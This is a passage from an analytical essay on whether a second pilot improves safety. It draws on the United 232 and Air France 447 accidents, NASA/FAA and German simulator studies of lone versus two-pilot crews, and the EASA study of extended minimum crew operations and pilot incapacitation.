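The off-duty instructor was sitting in first class and sent word through a flight attendant that he could help. The captain, who had almost 30,000 hours at United, invited him up immediately. The instructor reached the cockpit about 13 minutes after the failure. The captain told him they had no controls and sent him back to look at the wings. He reported that the inboard ailerons were slightly up and the spoilers locked down. The captain then put him on the throttles, which freed the captain and first officer to keep trying the flight controls. The aircraft constantly tended to turn right, so the instructor worked one throttle with each hand.

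The cockpit recording covers only the last 33 and a half minutes, but it shows everyone in the cockpit contributing ideas. The flight engineer passed on a flight attendant's report of damage and asked whether he should go and look. He returned and reported that the tail was damaged. When the crew were struggling to turn steeply enough, the first officer proposed going straight ahead and then starting a shallow descent. The captain had told the others that they would not make a runway, but he later decided to try for one at Sioux City, Iowa.

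People on the ground were less useful. An air traffic controller suggested Sioux City, which was already on the aircraft's path, but United's maintenance staff had no instructions that were new to the crew. Staff in the airline's flight operations office wanted to suggest Lincoln, Nebraska, which they thought might offer a longer runway and better winds, but their message went through a dispatcher and arrived too late to change the plan.

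The aircraft lined up with a closed runway about 6,600 feet long instead of the one of almost 9,000 feet that the controller had expected it to use. Left turns were so difficult that the captain continued towards the closed runway. Eighteen seconds before impact, he told the instructor to close the throttles. The instructor refused, saying that the uneven thrust was turning the aircraft and that they would lose it if he pulled the power off. Neither choice could have taken full effect in the time left. The right wing dropped and hit the ground first, and the aircraft rolled over, broke up and burned. The official death toll is 111, but one more passenger died of his injuries 31 days later.

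The NTSB later had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator that it had checked against the flight data. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped, that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway, and that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

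It also took the crew's cooperation as a sign of the value of CRM training. That is plausible, but the investigators had no untrained crew to compare with this one, and their simulator trials did not compare crews of different sizes. The accident also provides little evidence about how crews handle competing interpretations of a failure. The hydraulic gauges read zero almost at once and the controls were dead, so the pilots did not have to argue about what was wrong. The instructor mainly contributed another pair of hands and his full attention, both of which the job needed. United 232 is strong evidence that an extra pilot can share the work in an extreme emergency, but weaker evidence that an extra pilot will correct a wrong diagnosis.

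### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The crew of Air France 447 did need to make a diagnosis. The overnight flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris carried a captain and two first officers so that the pilots could take turns to rest. France's accident investigators, the BEA, could reconstruct the flight only after salvage teams recovered its recorders from the seabed in 2011. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) combines the flight data and the cockpit recording with careful guesses about what each pilot was thinking.

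The pilot flying, in the right seat, was the least experienced of the three. As they approached a belt of storms near the equator, he repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud. The captain did not adopt the idea or clearly explain why he preferred to wait. His calm was understandable, because the turbulence stayed light and there was little margin for a climb. But he went to rest without leaving instructions for crossing the storms or formally naming his replacement. He had only implied, while the other first officer was out of the cockpit, that the pilot flying would replace him.

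That first officer took the captain's seat and became the pilot monitoring. He had more than five times as many hours on this aircraft type as the pilot flying, and he held a management post at the airline's operations centre. He soon began to lead. After adjusting the weather radar, he suggested turning slightly left, and his colleague agreed. This is the kind of help that supporters of a second judgement hope a newly arrived pilot will give.

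At 2:10:05 a.m., the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days earlier. The flight control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

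In the new mode the aircraft still held its height fairly well by itself, so the pilots had only to keep the wings level with moderate control movements and work out what had failed. The pilot flying took the controls and struggled with the roll, but he also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA thinks he may have been startled, or trying to regain a few hundred feet that his display showed as lost. He may also have been half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted. He never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

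Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said they had lost the speeds. He was right, but neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The pilot monitoring began reading out ECAM messages in a disorganised way. None of the messages identified the speed readings as the problem, and one gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made flying too fast seem the greater danger.

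The pilot monitoring then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The BEA suspects that the pilot monitoring thought the problem was under control, because he went back to looking for the failure. He switched his colleague's display to another source of data, probably to give him a valid speed. This accidentally made the false reading last longer.

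Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying pushed the thrust to maximum and kept raising the nose. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three airspeed displays agreed again, at only 185 knots.

The pilot flying may have believed they were going too fast. He could hear the airflow and feel the aircraft shaking, which pilots sometimes mistake for signs of excessive speed. He later said he had the impression of speed, and he reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. A guidance display also showed a command to raise the nose, and he may have thought the aircraft could not stall. If so, he followed misleading guidance from the automation and disregarded a correct stall warning.

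The pilot monitoring had checked the speeds, the icing and the sources of data, and he seems to have run out of explanations. His main aim now was to get the captain back, and he called him repeatedly. Five seconds before the captain arrived, the pilot monitoring announced that he was taking the controls. The pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying so. Each pilot on an Airbus has a small sidestick, and it is hard for one to see what the other is doing with theirs.

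The captain entered the cockpit a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up. The first officers told him they had lost control and tried everything. He had missed the climb that caused the stall, and the stall warning stopped as he arrived because the speed readings had become invalid again. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to trigger it. The captain appears to have relied on the aircraft's nose angle and engine power, neither of which showed the stall by itself.

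Near the end, both first officers moved their sidesticks at the same time, and the pilot flying told his colleague to take the controls. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA thinks that by the time the aircraft had fallen to about 31,500 feet, only a very determined crew that understood what was happening might have saved it.

The three pilots missed the stall partly because they had similar reasons to miss it. The first officers had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and simulator sessions hadn't prepared them for the shock of an unexpected failure. Their doubts about the warning were also normal. When the BEA looked at earlier losses of airspeed on similar aircraft, almost all the crews who had heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The pilots' errors were therefore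 correlated, and a third pilot from the same airline did not catch them.

Even so, one of the three pilots, the pilot monitoring, told his colleague early on to descend. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but good enough for the moment. As at Portland, the person at the controls did not act sufficiently on useful advice. The pilot monitoring lacked clear authority to insist, and his colleague's agreement made insisting seem unnecessary. Ordinary deference to rank does not explain the failure, because the pilot monitoring had more experience and was already leading.

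### Time, information and control

The most obvious difference is time. The United 232 crew had 44 minutes between the burst and the crash, and the instructor was there for about 31 of them. The Air France captain had two minutes and 46 seconds after he returned, which made it almost impossible for him to ask what had happened, work out the failure for himself and test his explanation against the others' account. But time alone was not enough, since the crew at Portland had more of it than either of these crews and still ran out of fuel.

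The information also reached people in different forms. On United 232, the captain could sum up the situation for a newcomer by saying they had no hydraulic fluid, and the instructor could confirm part of this by looking at the wings. The Air France captain heard that his colleagues had lost control, so he knew how bad things were but not what to do. It would have helped him more to hear that the airspeed readings had failed and the aircraft had climbed 3,000 feet before it started falling. At Portland, everyone had the same fuel figures, but nobody used them to work out the latest time the aircraft could land.

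United 232 had the clearest division of work. The instructor worked the throttles, the captain and first officer worked the flight controls, and the captain made the decisions. On Air France 447, the first officers sensibly began with one flying and the other diagnosing the failure, but this division soon broke down. The senior first officer tried to lead and then to take the controls, but neither settled who was in charge. The BEA found that Air France did not systematically train first officers to stand in for a captain. A firmer chain of command is not always the remedy, however, because at Portland the captain was plainly in charge, and that made it easier for his mistake to go uncorrected.

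How the pilots dealt with doubts matters more to the case for a second judgement. The instructor on United 232 refused an order and immediately gave his reason, so the captain knew exactly where they disagreed. The Portland captain answered the questions about fuel but didn't address the worry behind them. When one pilot on Air France 447 questioned the climb, the other agreed but corrected it too little. After voicing a concern and hearing "okay", a monitoring pilot therefore has to check whether the aircraft or the plan has actually changed.

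These differences cannot be fully separated. The United 232 crew understood what had failed but could barely fly the aircraft, while the Air France crew did not understand the failure, even though they could still fly theirs. Good teamwork is probably easier when everyone can see what is wrong.

United 232 and Air France 447 were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often extra pilots help. The fourteen accidents that Sarter and colleagues selected cannot show this either. In *Case Study United Airlines 232*, Albright calls the crew's performance a "textbook example" of CRM, and textbooks include it because it was so remarkable. Air France 447 became famous after the aircraft vanished into the Atlantic and searchers took 22 months to find the wreckage. Accident investigations also leave out cases in which a second pilot helps prevent an accident, such as when a first officer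 points out that fuel is low and the captain lands.

The earlier airspeed failures that the BEA examined are a slightly better guide, because the investigators chose them for the type of failure rather than for fame. The crews tended not to use the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and those who heard a stall warning mostly doubted it, but they survived. Confusion about the speeds was therefore survivable, at least for a crew of two or more, and the long climb made it fatal on Air France 447.

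## The NASA and FAA simulator experiment: two pilots, one resting, or one

NASA and the FAA compared crew sizes in a simulator with 36 airline pilots in 18 crews. The crews faced failures with both pilots at work, with one pilot resting when the failure began, or with one pilot alone. All of them landed, including the pilots flying alone, though some of the landings would have damaged a real aircraft.

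### How the experiment worked

The pilots were all men, came from five airlines and were current on the Boeing 737-800. The two pilots in each crew worked for the same airline, so they knew the same procedures. They flew from Denver to Albuquerque, about 85 minutes in normal conditions, in an FAA simulator certified for airline training. A live controller handled their radio calls and another member of the team played the airline's dispatcher.

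The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Full crew.** The captain and first officer were both at work throughout.
- **One pilot resting.** The captain sat in the cockpit, cut off from its sights and sounds, while the first officer flew. After the failure, the captain had to wait two minutes before he could help.
- **One pilot alone.** A captain or a first officer flew from the left seat with no colleague.

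The resting captains were not asleep, so the experiment does not cover sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking.

Each crew faced six failures over two days. A hydraulic leak and a broken generator drive shaft set off warnings but left one autopilot available. The loss of both generators also set off warnings and disabled the autopilot for the rest of the flight. An airspeed failure set off no warning at first. The other two were a fuel leak and a rudder trim runaway, in which the rudder moves to one side without the pilot's command.

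For each of the failures described in detail below, six runs had a full crew, six had a resting captain and six had a lone pilot. Different people flew in each group, which the papers call a between-subjects design. A few unusually good or bad pilots could therefore create a difference between groups that looks like an effect of crew size. In the generator failure, a recently hired first officer was among the best performers and a captain with many flying hours was the worst. Every crew began with a normal flight together, and by the later runs the pilots had good reason to expect a failure.

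The researchers timed the checklists and recorded missed steps, diversions and how accurately the pilots flew. After each run the pilots rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. They also rated safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

### A hydraulic leak before the descent

In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a leak that drained one of the 737's two main hydraulic systems about five minutes before the descent. The other system could still power all the flight controls, but the failure disconnected the autopilot in use, and the pilots had to lower the landing gear by hand.

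Full crews started the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, and pilots in the other two conditions took roughly three times as long. For crews with a resting captain, the enforced wait explains most of the delay. In five of those six crews, nobody started the checklist until he was back. Lone pilots had no such wait, but they had to fly by hand while they found the right page of the handbook.

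Once pilots had opened the checklist, they took an average of 3.3 minutes to finish it, with no significant difference by crew size. Kramer and colleagues conclude that a lone pilot took three times as long to troubleshoot and attend to the failure, but their figures support this only for the time taken to start the checklist.

No full crew missed a checklist step. One lone first officer forgot a nose wheel steering switch, and one lone captain forgot to move the landing gear lever, which set off a warning as he landed. A crew with a resting captain missed two steps, including turning off pumps that could have burned out or started a fire. When the captain returned, the first officer had the checklist open on his lap but didn't say how far he had got. The captain assumed that the early steps were done, a mistake that a pilot working alone could not have made.

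Two lone pilots also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. A captain who meant to hold his altitude selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. He noticed the descent but blamed the wrong setting, and worked out the real cause only after the run. A first officer left the autopilot off for almost ten minutes while he worked through the checklist, and the aircraft descended 12,000 feet while he wasn't actively flying it. Luckily, a controller had already cleared him to descend.

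All 18 runs continued to Albuquerque, which was the best choice so close to the destination, and ended in safe landings.

### Losing both generators

The generator failure was much harder. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues cut the power at 36,000 feet, with the backup generator in the tail already out of service. The cockpit went dark and alarms sounded before the battery restored some of the instruments, with power guaranteed for 30 minutes. The autopilot, automatic throttle, weather radar, one radio and all the right-hand displays no longer worked. The pilot in the left seat had to fly by hand, at night, all the way to the runway.

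Full crews again started the right checklist soonest. Crews with a resting captain started it almost four minutes later, although the captain was away for only two minutes. The researchers attribute the extra delay to the loss of automation. The seating may have added to it, because the first officer was flying from the right seat, where the displays had just failed.

The crews then had to choose an airport. Denver was the obvious one, but it had thunderstorms and cloud down to 500 feet. Grand Junction had no cloud below 10,000 feet, and the controller was supposed to mention it to any crew that asked about better weather. The lone pilots decided almost at once to divert, and all six went to Denver without looking for better weather nearby. Three of the full crews asked the controller, and three went to Grand Junction. One crew with a resting captain headed for Santa Fe and took 48 minutes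 to land, well beyond the battery's guaranteed life.

Choosing Denver quickly was defensible with so little battery power. Still, the difference is some of the experiment's better evidence that a second pilot can lead a crew to consider more options. It may have been larger than it looks, because in two early runs the controller failed to mention Grand Junction when he should have.

Every crew strayed outside the limits for a stable approach at some point below 1,000 feet. Lone pilots varied most in how well they followed the glide path, but the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. Crews did much better when the monitoring pilot called out deviations early or told the other pilot which way to steer.

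One pilot flying alone never extended the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140, which was too fast for the tyres. He ran off the side of the runway and then steered back on, as did a crew whose captain had been resting. Three pilots, one of them alone, landed hard enough to collapse tyres. None of the full crews made these errors.

A second pilot did not help with every problem. The cabin lost pressure in 17 of the 18 runs, and the only exception was a run flown by a lone pilot. No crew understood that manual pressurisation would work only if an air-conditioning unit was running. The simulator probably made the problem harder to spot, since pilots said that in a real aircraft their ears would have warned them.

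### Choosing the right checklist

The broken drive shaft is a better test of diagnosis. It set off several warnings with separate checklists, and only one checklist included disconnecting the damaged drive, which could otherwise have led to an engine fire. Four of the six full crews used that checklist before landing, compared with two of the six lone pilots and two of the six crews with a resting captain. Kramer and colleagues report that one lone pilot was so busy that he ran no checklist.

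Suppose that a pilot working alone finds the right checklist one time in three, and that a pair succeeds whenever either pilot finds it. If the two pilots' errors are unrelated, pairs should succeed five times in nine, or about 56 percent of the time. The full crews managed 67 percent, which is consistent with each pilot making a separate diagnosis, but also with chance. If crew size made no difference, the full crews would still do at least this well about one time in five.

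The crews with a resting captain did no better than the lone pilots, although in all but one of these crews the captain returned before anyone opened a checklist, so two pilots were available to make the choice. The first officer had briefed the captain on his return, and may have passed on his own interpretation of the problem along with the facts. In the hydraulic runs, Kramer and colleagues noticed that a returning captain had not seen the failure develop and that the first officer had already reset the cautions. If this also happened in the drive shaft runs, the captain was less likely to contribute an independent diagnosis, but six crews are too few to establish this.

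The main results, with six runs in each condition, were:

| Result | Full crew | Captain resting at first | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: runs with a missed checklist step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Drive shaft: runs that used the critical checklist | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Generators: asked about better weather | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Generators: landed somewhere other than Denver | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Generators: ran off the side of the runway | 0 | 1 | 1 |
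| Generators: landed hard enough to collapse tyres | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Generators: average workload of the pilot flying | 64 | 65 | 74 |

### Safe recoveries that pilots called unacceptable

According to the abstract of the generator paper, workload and perceived safety were unacceptable for reduced crews. The detailed results support a narrower conclusion. Lone pilots reported a higher workload, but the difference was not statistically significant. They rated safety at 4.8 on average, which the researchers classed as unacceptable. The other two conditions averaged 2.5 and 3.0, on the acceptable side of the scale.

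*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the team's overview of all the failures, which did find a significant increase in workload for lone pilots. Combining the failures gives more runs, so a real difference is easier to detect. The same overview rates safety after a failure as unacceptable both for lone pilots and for crews with a resting captain, yet it describes "safe recoveries, even in SPO" (single-pilot operations). Aircraft ran off the runway after the generator failure, so "safe" is too strong a word for those recoveries.

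Both findings can be true, because we can learn little about rare disasters from a small number of successful landings. If a lone pilot would crash after one in every hundred such failures, a rate no airline or regulator would accept, there would still be about an 83 percent chance that all 18 lone flights landed.

The safety ratings are weaker evidence than the missed steps and altitude losses, though there were few of these. Pilots who flew alone called safety unacceptable even when nothing failed, so they were rating what might have happened as well as what did. Airline pilots also have an interest in keeping two people in the cockpit. The team had not finished analysing the pilots' errors when it published the overview.

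### Extra work or a missing check?

Removing a pilot takes away both a pair of hands and a second judgement, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The late start on checklists seems to be mainly a workload problem. According to Werfelman, the researchers found that pilots dropped tasks once their workload passed certain limits, and made errors as they did so.

A colleague could have caught the forgotten flaps or the wrong autopilot mode with an ordinary cross-check, without any special insight into the failure. A machine could catch some of these mistakes too, and an automatic warning did alert one lone captain to his landing gear lever. The choice of Grand Junction and the drive shaft diagnosis bear most directly on whether a second person interprets a failure differently. Even in those cases, a lone pilot may simply have been too busy to think of the better answer.

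To separate the two effects, researchers could give some lone pilots an assistant who reads checklists and works switches on request but never volunteers an opinion. If those pilots did as well as full crews, the second pilot's main contribution would be labour.

The cockpit also gave full crews an advantage. The 737 first flew in 1967, and the 737-800 has no built-in electronic checklists, system diagrams or modern central alerting system. The pilots had not been trained to fly it alone. Single-pilot airliners, as Harris describes them, would have cockpits designed for one person from the start. The lone pilots in Oklahoma City had the usual controller and dispatcher, but not the ground stations that NASA tested in separate simulations or the advanced automation that Matessa and colleagues envisage. After the generator failure, the crews that considered calling the dispatcher decided against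 it, because with only one radio they would have stopped hearing air traffic control.

The experiment is therefore a fair test of what happens when one pilot of a present-day 737 becomes incapacitated. It is much weaker evidence about aircraft designed for a single pilot, because nobody in the study flew one.

### Fourteen pilots in a German A320 simulator

Faulhaber (2019), in *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, addressed one weakness of the American design by having the same pilots fly both alone and with a colleague. Fourteen pilots each flew six short approaches to Frankfurt by hand in an Airbus A320 simulator. They flew once alone and once in a crew in each of three situations: calm air, turbulence, and an engine fire at 1,800 feet. Half of them started alone, so practice should not have favoured either crew size.

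| Average workload, 0 to 100 | With a colleague | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| Turbulence | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| Engine fire | 50.3 | 56.9 |

The overall effect of crew size was not statistically significant. Faulhaber also analysed the six parts of the questionnaire separately and found that lone pilots reported significantly more time pressure and frustration. Neither result would pass the stricter threshold researchers often use when they run six tests at once. Several pilots said afterwards that they did not see workload as a major obstacle to flying alone.

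One of the lone pilots crashed, however. During the engine fire, the pilot mistook the warning for raised landing gear for the fire alarm, and realised the mistake just before touchdown. In the two-pilot runs, the pilot flying sometimes got distracted too and forgot to ask for the landing checklist, but the other pilot reminded them. Average workload is a poor measure of this kind of protection, because a single reminder takes almost no effort and can prevent a crash.

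Some pilots also seemed willing to do more with a colleague beside them. Four carried out the engine fire procedure thoroughly when they had company, but skipped or abandoned it when alone. One explained that it would be risky without another person watching. Six others ignored the procedure in both conditions to concentrate on landing. Each approach lasted only about two and a half minutes, so leaving it out was not necessarily a mistake. Nine of the 14 talked themselves through the landing when alone, some making the same calls they would have made to a colleague.

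### Airspeed failures and better displays

One of the failures in the American experiment resembled the start of Air France 447. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017) gave pilots false airspeed readings. When the autopilot stayed available, as it did in this failure and in the hydraulic leak, crews with a resting captain were about two minutes behind full crews, roughly the time he was away. The NASA team later cited the airspeed runs as evidence that such failures still confuse airline pilots.

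The team then tried to make the diagnosis easier. In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues gave 12 airline crews two failures in another 737-800 simulator: a hydraulic leak and a blocked airspeed probe on the captain's side. Each crew handled one failure with interactive electronic checklists and the usual displays, and the other with shorter checklists and a screen showing diagrams of what had failed and what still worked.

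With the new equipment, the crews' median completion time fell from 8.0 minutes to 4.7 for the hydraulic checklist and from 6.6 minutes to 2.5 for the airspeed checklist. During the hydraulic leak, one of the six crews using the usual displays made a checklist error, and none of the crews using the new displays did. Reported workload did not change significantly for either failure.

Some of the gain came from having less to read, because the designers had moved notes from the checklists to the diagrams, cutting the airspeed checklist by half and the hydraulic one by a quarter. Practice may also have helped, since every crew used the new displays last, after two earlier flights. But the improvement in speed is large enough that the displays probably account for part of it. All the crews had two pilots, so the test cannot show how much the same equipment would help a pilot flying alone. It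 might help a lone pilot more, since nobody else is there to read the checklist, or less, if the main difficulty is finding time to look at the screen.

New displays also help only if pilots look at them before acting. One crew that had them received a false warning of excessive speed and descended before checking either the display or the checklist. The descent then made the aircraft exceed its speed limit.

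More advanced systems can mislead pilots just as a damaged gauge can. Etherington and colleagues describe a simulator session with two recently certified types of aircraft that compare several airspeed probes and show the pilots the result. They blocked the probes one at a time. When all three had failed, one aircraft switched to a calculated speed and warned both pilots. The other kept its automation engaged and followed the false readings, adding power in a descent until it exceeded its design limits. It also warned that the standby airspeed display had failed, although only that display still showed the correct speed.

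## The European study of leaving one pilot alone in cruise

The captains who rested in the NASA and FAA simulator stayed awake and could help after two minutes. Under the manufacturers' proposal for extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), the second pilot would be asleep. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, to study whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. In June 2025 the researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from finding that a lone pilot in cruise is unsafe.

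### What the manufacturers want to do

A solo segment would begin only if the autopilot was on, the aircraft had no serious failures, and no bad weather or airspace problems were expected. Before one pilot left to rest, the two would brief each other on the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something went wrong. If a problem was too much for one person, the pilot flying would end the segment early and call the other back.

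Airline pilots in Europe already spend short periods as the only one monitoring the flight. EASA's guidance on *controlled rest* lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then allows 20 minutes for recovery before that pilot may take the controls. Pilots also leave the cockpit to use the toilet. The fair comparison for eMCO is therefore with today's flights, not with an ideal flight on which two alert pilots watch each other throughout.

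In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain that single-pilot operations (SiPO) would require more than a change to the European two-pilot rule. Under a separate design rule, the manufacturer would have to show that one pilot could handle navigation, communication, systems and command decisions in every phase of flight. The rules are stricter for airliners than for the small aircraft that one pilot may fly, partly because an airliner carries ten to a hundred times as many people.

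The same report lists the design aims that Airbus presented for eMCO in 2022. The aircraft should cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload, give more help with system failures, withstand abnormal events, limit errors and make toilet breaks safe. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of how they would achieve these aims.

### How the researchers worked

The project team first described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking. They then went through the list again, assuming one pilot was asleep, and looked for what was missing. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator trials.

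Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* covers a trial on sleep, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025) covers the other trial, which dealt with emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine crews each faced a sick passenger on one flight and a double hydraulic failure on another. The captain always rested while the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone.

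Both trials assumed a solo segment of up to 150 minutes, including time for the resting pilot to wake up, recover and hear a briefing. But in the A350 trial, the lone pilots called their captains back after only 10 to 38 minutes. The captains had spent the time in a briefing room or a coffee bar and knew the call was coming, so this trial provides no evidence about how well people think when they have just woken up.

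### Waking up to an emergency

Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research that EASA's *Duration of Sleep Inertia* reviewed for the project. The effect probably fades fastest at first, but how it varies between people and situations is not well understood. People are poor judges of their own sleep inertia and may think they are ready before they are.

An obvious precaution is to make the returning pilot wait. In the A350 trial, captains could watch and listen but were not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. Five of the nine did not fully follow this rule during the medical emergency, and six did not during the hydraulic failure. Some started calculating landing distances, and others joined in the choice of airport. Pilots called the fixed wait artificial, especially for a captain, who is responsible for the flight. Joining in early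 probably did little harm here because the captains were fully awake, but a captain who had really been asleep might be just as eager to help while being less able to do so.

Obeying the rule can also be risky. A lone pilot kept flying towards Iceland, away from airports in Britain, while he waited until his captain was allowed to help. Both main hydraulic systems had failed, and he had received a red message to land as soon as possible.

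The A320 trial produced the study's best evidence in favour of eMCO. Crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted solo segment as well as they did when both pilots had been on duty, and the researchers found no effect of sleep inertia on their performance. But few crews took part. The resting pilot was also already awake and had been back in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire began, so the trial did not test a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep. Crews found it hard to come together as a team again after the interruption. The researchers had given them no set procedure for the briefing when the resting pilot returned, so a good one might help.

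The pilot who stays awake can also have trouble staying alert. Rutten and colleagues report that 80 percent of the A320 crews described high fatigue during the solo segment. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers found no good evidence on how being alone for long periods affects a pilot, so it is unclear how much of this tiredness came from solitude rather than the tedium of any long cruise.

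Even a healthy, alert pilot may have to leave the seat. Pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is about as long as a solo segment.

### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

If the lone pilot passes out, the autopilot will normally keep the aircraft flying, but someone or something has to raise the alarm, which at present is mostly the other pilot's job. In a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot's performance fades without an obvious collapse, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of about 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues want any automatic detector to do about as well. The benchmark is old, and crews trained in CRM may now be quicker.

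Once the other pilot notices the incapacitation, the flight is likely to end safely. The *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), states that training can virtually eliminate the danger from a physically incapacitated pilot in a crew with more than one pilot. American records from the 1980s list 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

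Machines are much worse at this than colleagues are. Each method that the researchers considered has a serious weakness:

- **Cameras** can measure how long a pilot's eyelids stay closed, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat them.
- **Body sensors** can record heart or brain activity, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them.
- **Software** can look for illogical control inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long stretches of cruise.
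- **A button that the pilot must press at intervals**, like the safety devices on trains, could fill those silences but might raise false alarms or interrupt other work.
- **Cabin crew** could look in every 15 minutes or so, but they might arrive too late and miss subtle signs. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

A colleague can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or a strange remark, and then ask a question.

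The gap already exists whenever one pilot leaves the cockpit. Dubois's *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* describes a Spanish investigation into a flight on which the remaining pilot became incapacitated and the aircraft flew on autopilot alone for about ten minutes. Solo segments of more than two hours would give such an event far more time to happen.

### One in a million

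Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at about one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65. They don't give a unit of time, but they almost certainly mean per hour. Aviation doctors often use a "1 percent rule", which allows a pilot no more than a 1 percent chance of incapacitation in a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 1.1 in a million per hour. The American rate that Harris cites, 0.58 per million flight hours, is similar. The project's SiPO report gives 0.45 medical incapacitations per *10* million flight hours, which looks like an error for 0.45 per million.

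Suppose that airlines made 1,000 long-haul flights a day under eMCO, and that both pilots on each flight took one solo turn of two and a half hours:

- **Solo flying in a year:** 1,000 flights × 365 days × 5 hours = about 1.8 million hours
- **Sudden, complete incapacitations while alone:** 1.8 million ÷ 1 million = about 1.8 a year

About twice a year, then, an alarm would have to wake a pilot whose colleague had collapsed. An accident would usually require something else to go wrong before the woken pilot had recovered from sleep. If an event needing prompt action by a pilot occurs once in every 1,000 hours of cruise, the chance of one in any particular 35 minutes is about 0.06 percent, and the two emergencies would coincide roughly once in a thousand years.

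The calculation makes sudden collapse look manageable if the alarm and the autopilot work, but it assumes that the two emergencies are unrelated. A rapid loss of cabin pressure could cause both and leave the aircraft without a working pilot. At 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act usefully.

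Partial incapacitation is probably much more common than sudden collapse, although the evidence is weaker. Pilots who answered the project's survey noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is 2,000 times the assumed rate of sudden collapse. In the example above, that rate would mean about ten cases a day among pilots flying alone.

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Simons) drew partly on a survey of about 6,300 respondents, of whom 4,161 gave information on incapacitation or impairment. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so the answers probably include many pilots who were just very tired. Pilots also chose whether to respond to an open invitation that Franklin posted on an EASA site, and those who had seen a colleague struggle or who disliked the idea of eMCO may have been keener to reply. Even if subtle incapacitation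 were only a hundredth as common as reported, it would still be 20 times as common as sudden collapse.

### A diversion to a closed airport

The sick passenger in the A350 trial was on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. He felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover, and then became critically ill. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed, and one pilot flying alone turned towards Lisbon without noticing.

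Rutten and colleagues use his mistake to show how vulnerable a decision by one person can be. The crew corrected it after the captain returned and the two pilots went through FORDEC, a method that several airlines use for difficult decisions. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, where the last step is to check whether the choice still makes sense. The crew went to Faro instead, which added only a few minutes.

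According to the detailed account of the trial, the lone pilot found the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain, who had apparently already asked controllers for directions to Lisbon. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to choose Lisbon, after missing the notice about the airport. On this evidence, the second pilot helped by giving the first a reason to go over the facts again, not by independently spotting the error. The researchers recommend that pilots explain problems aloud even when alone, as programmers sometimes do to a rubber duck.

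In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. Crews later changed four of those choices:

| Lone pilot's choice | Crew's final choice | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Faro | Lisbon had closed |
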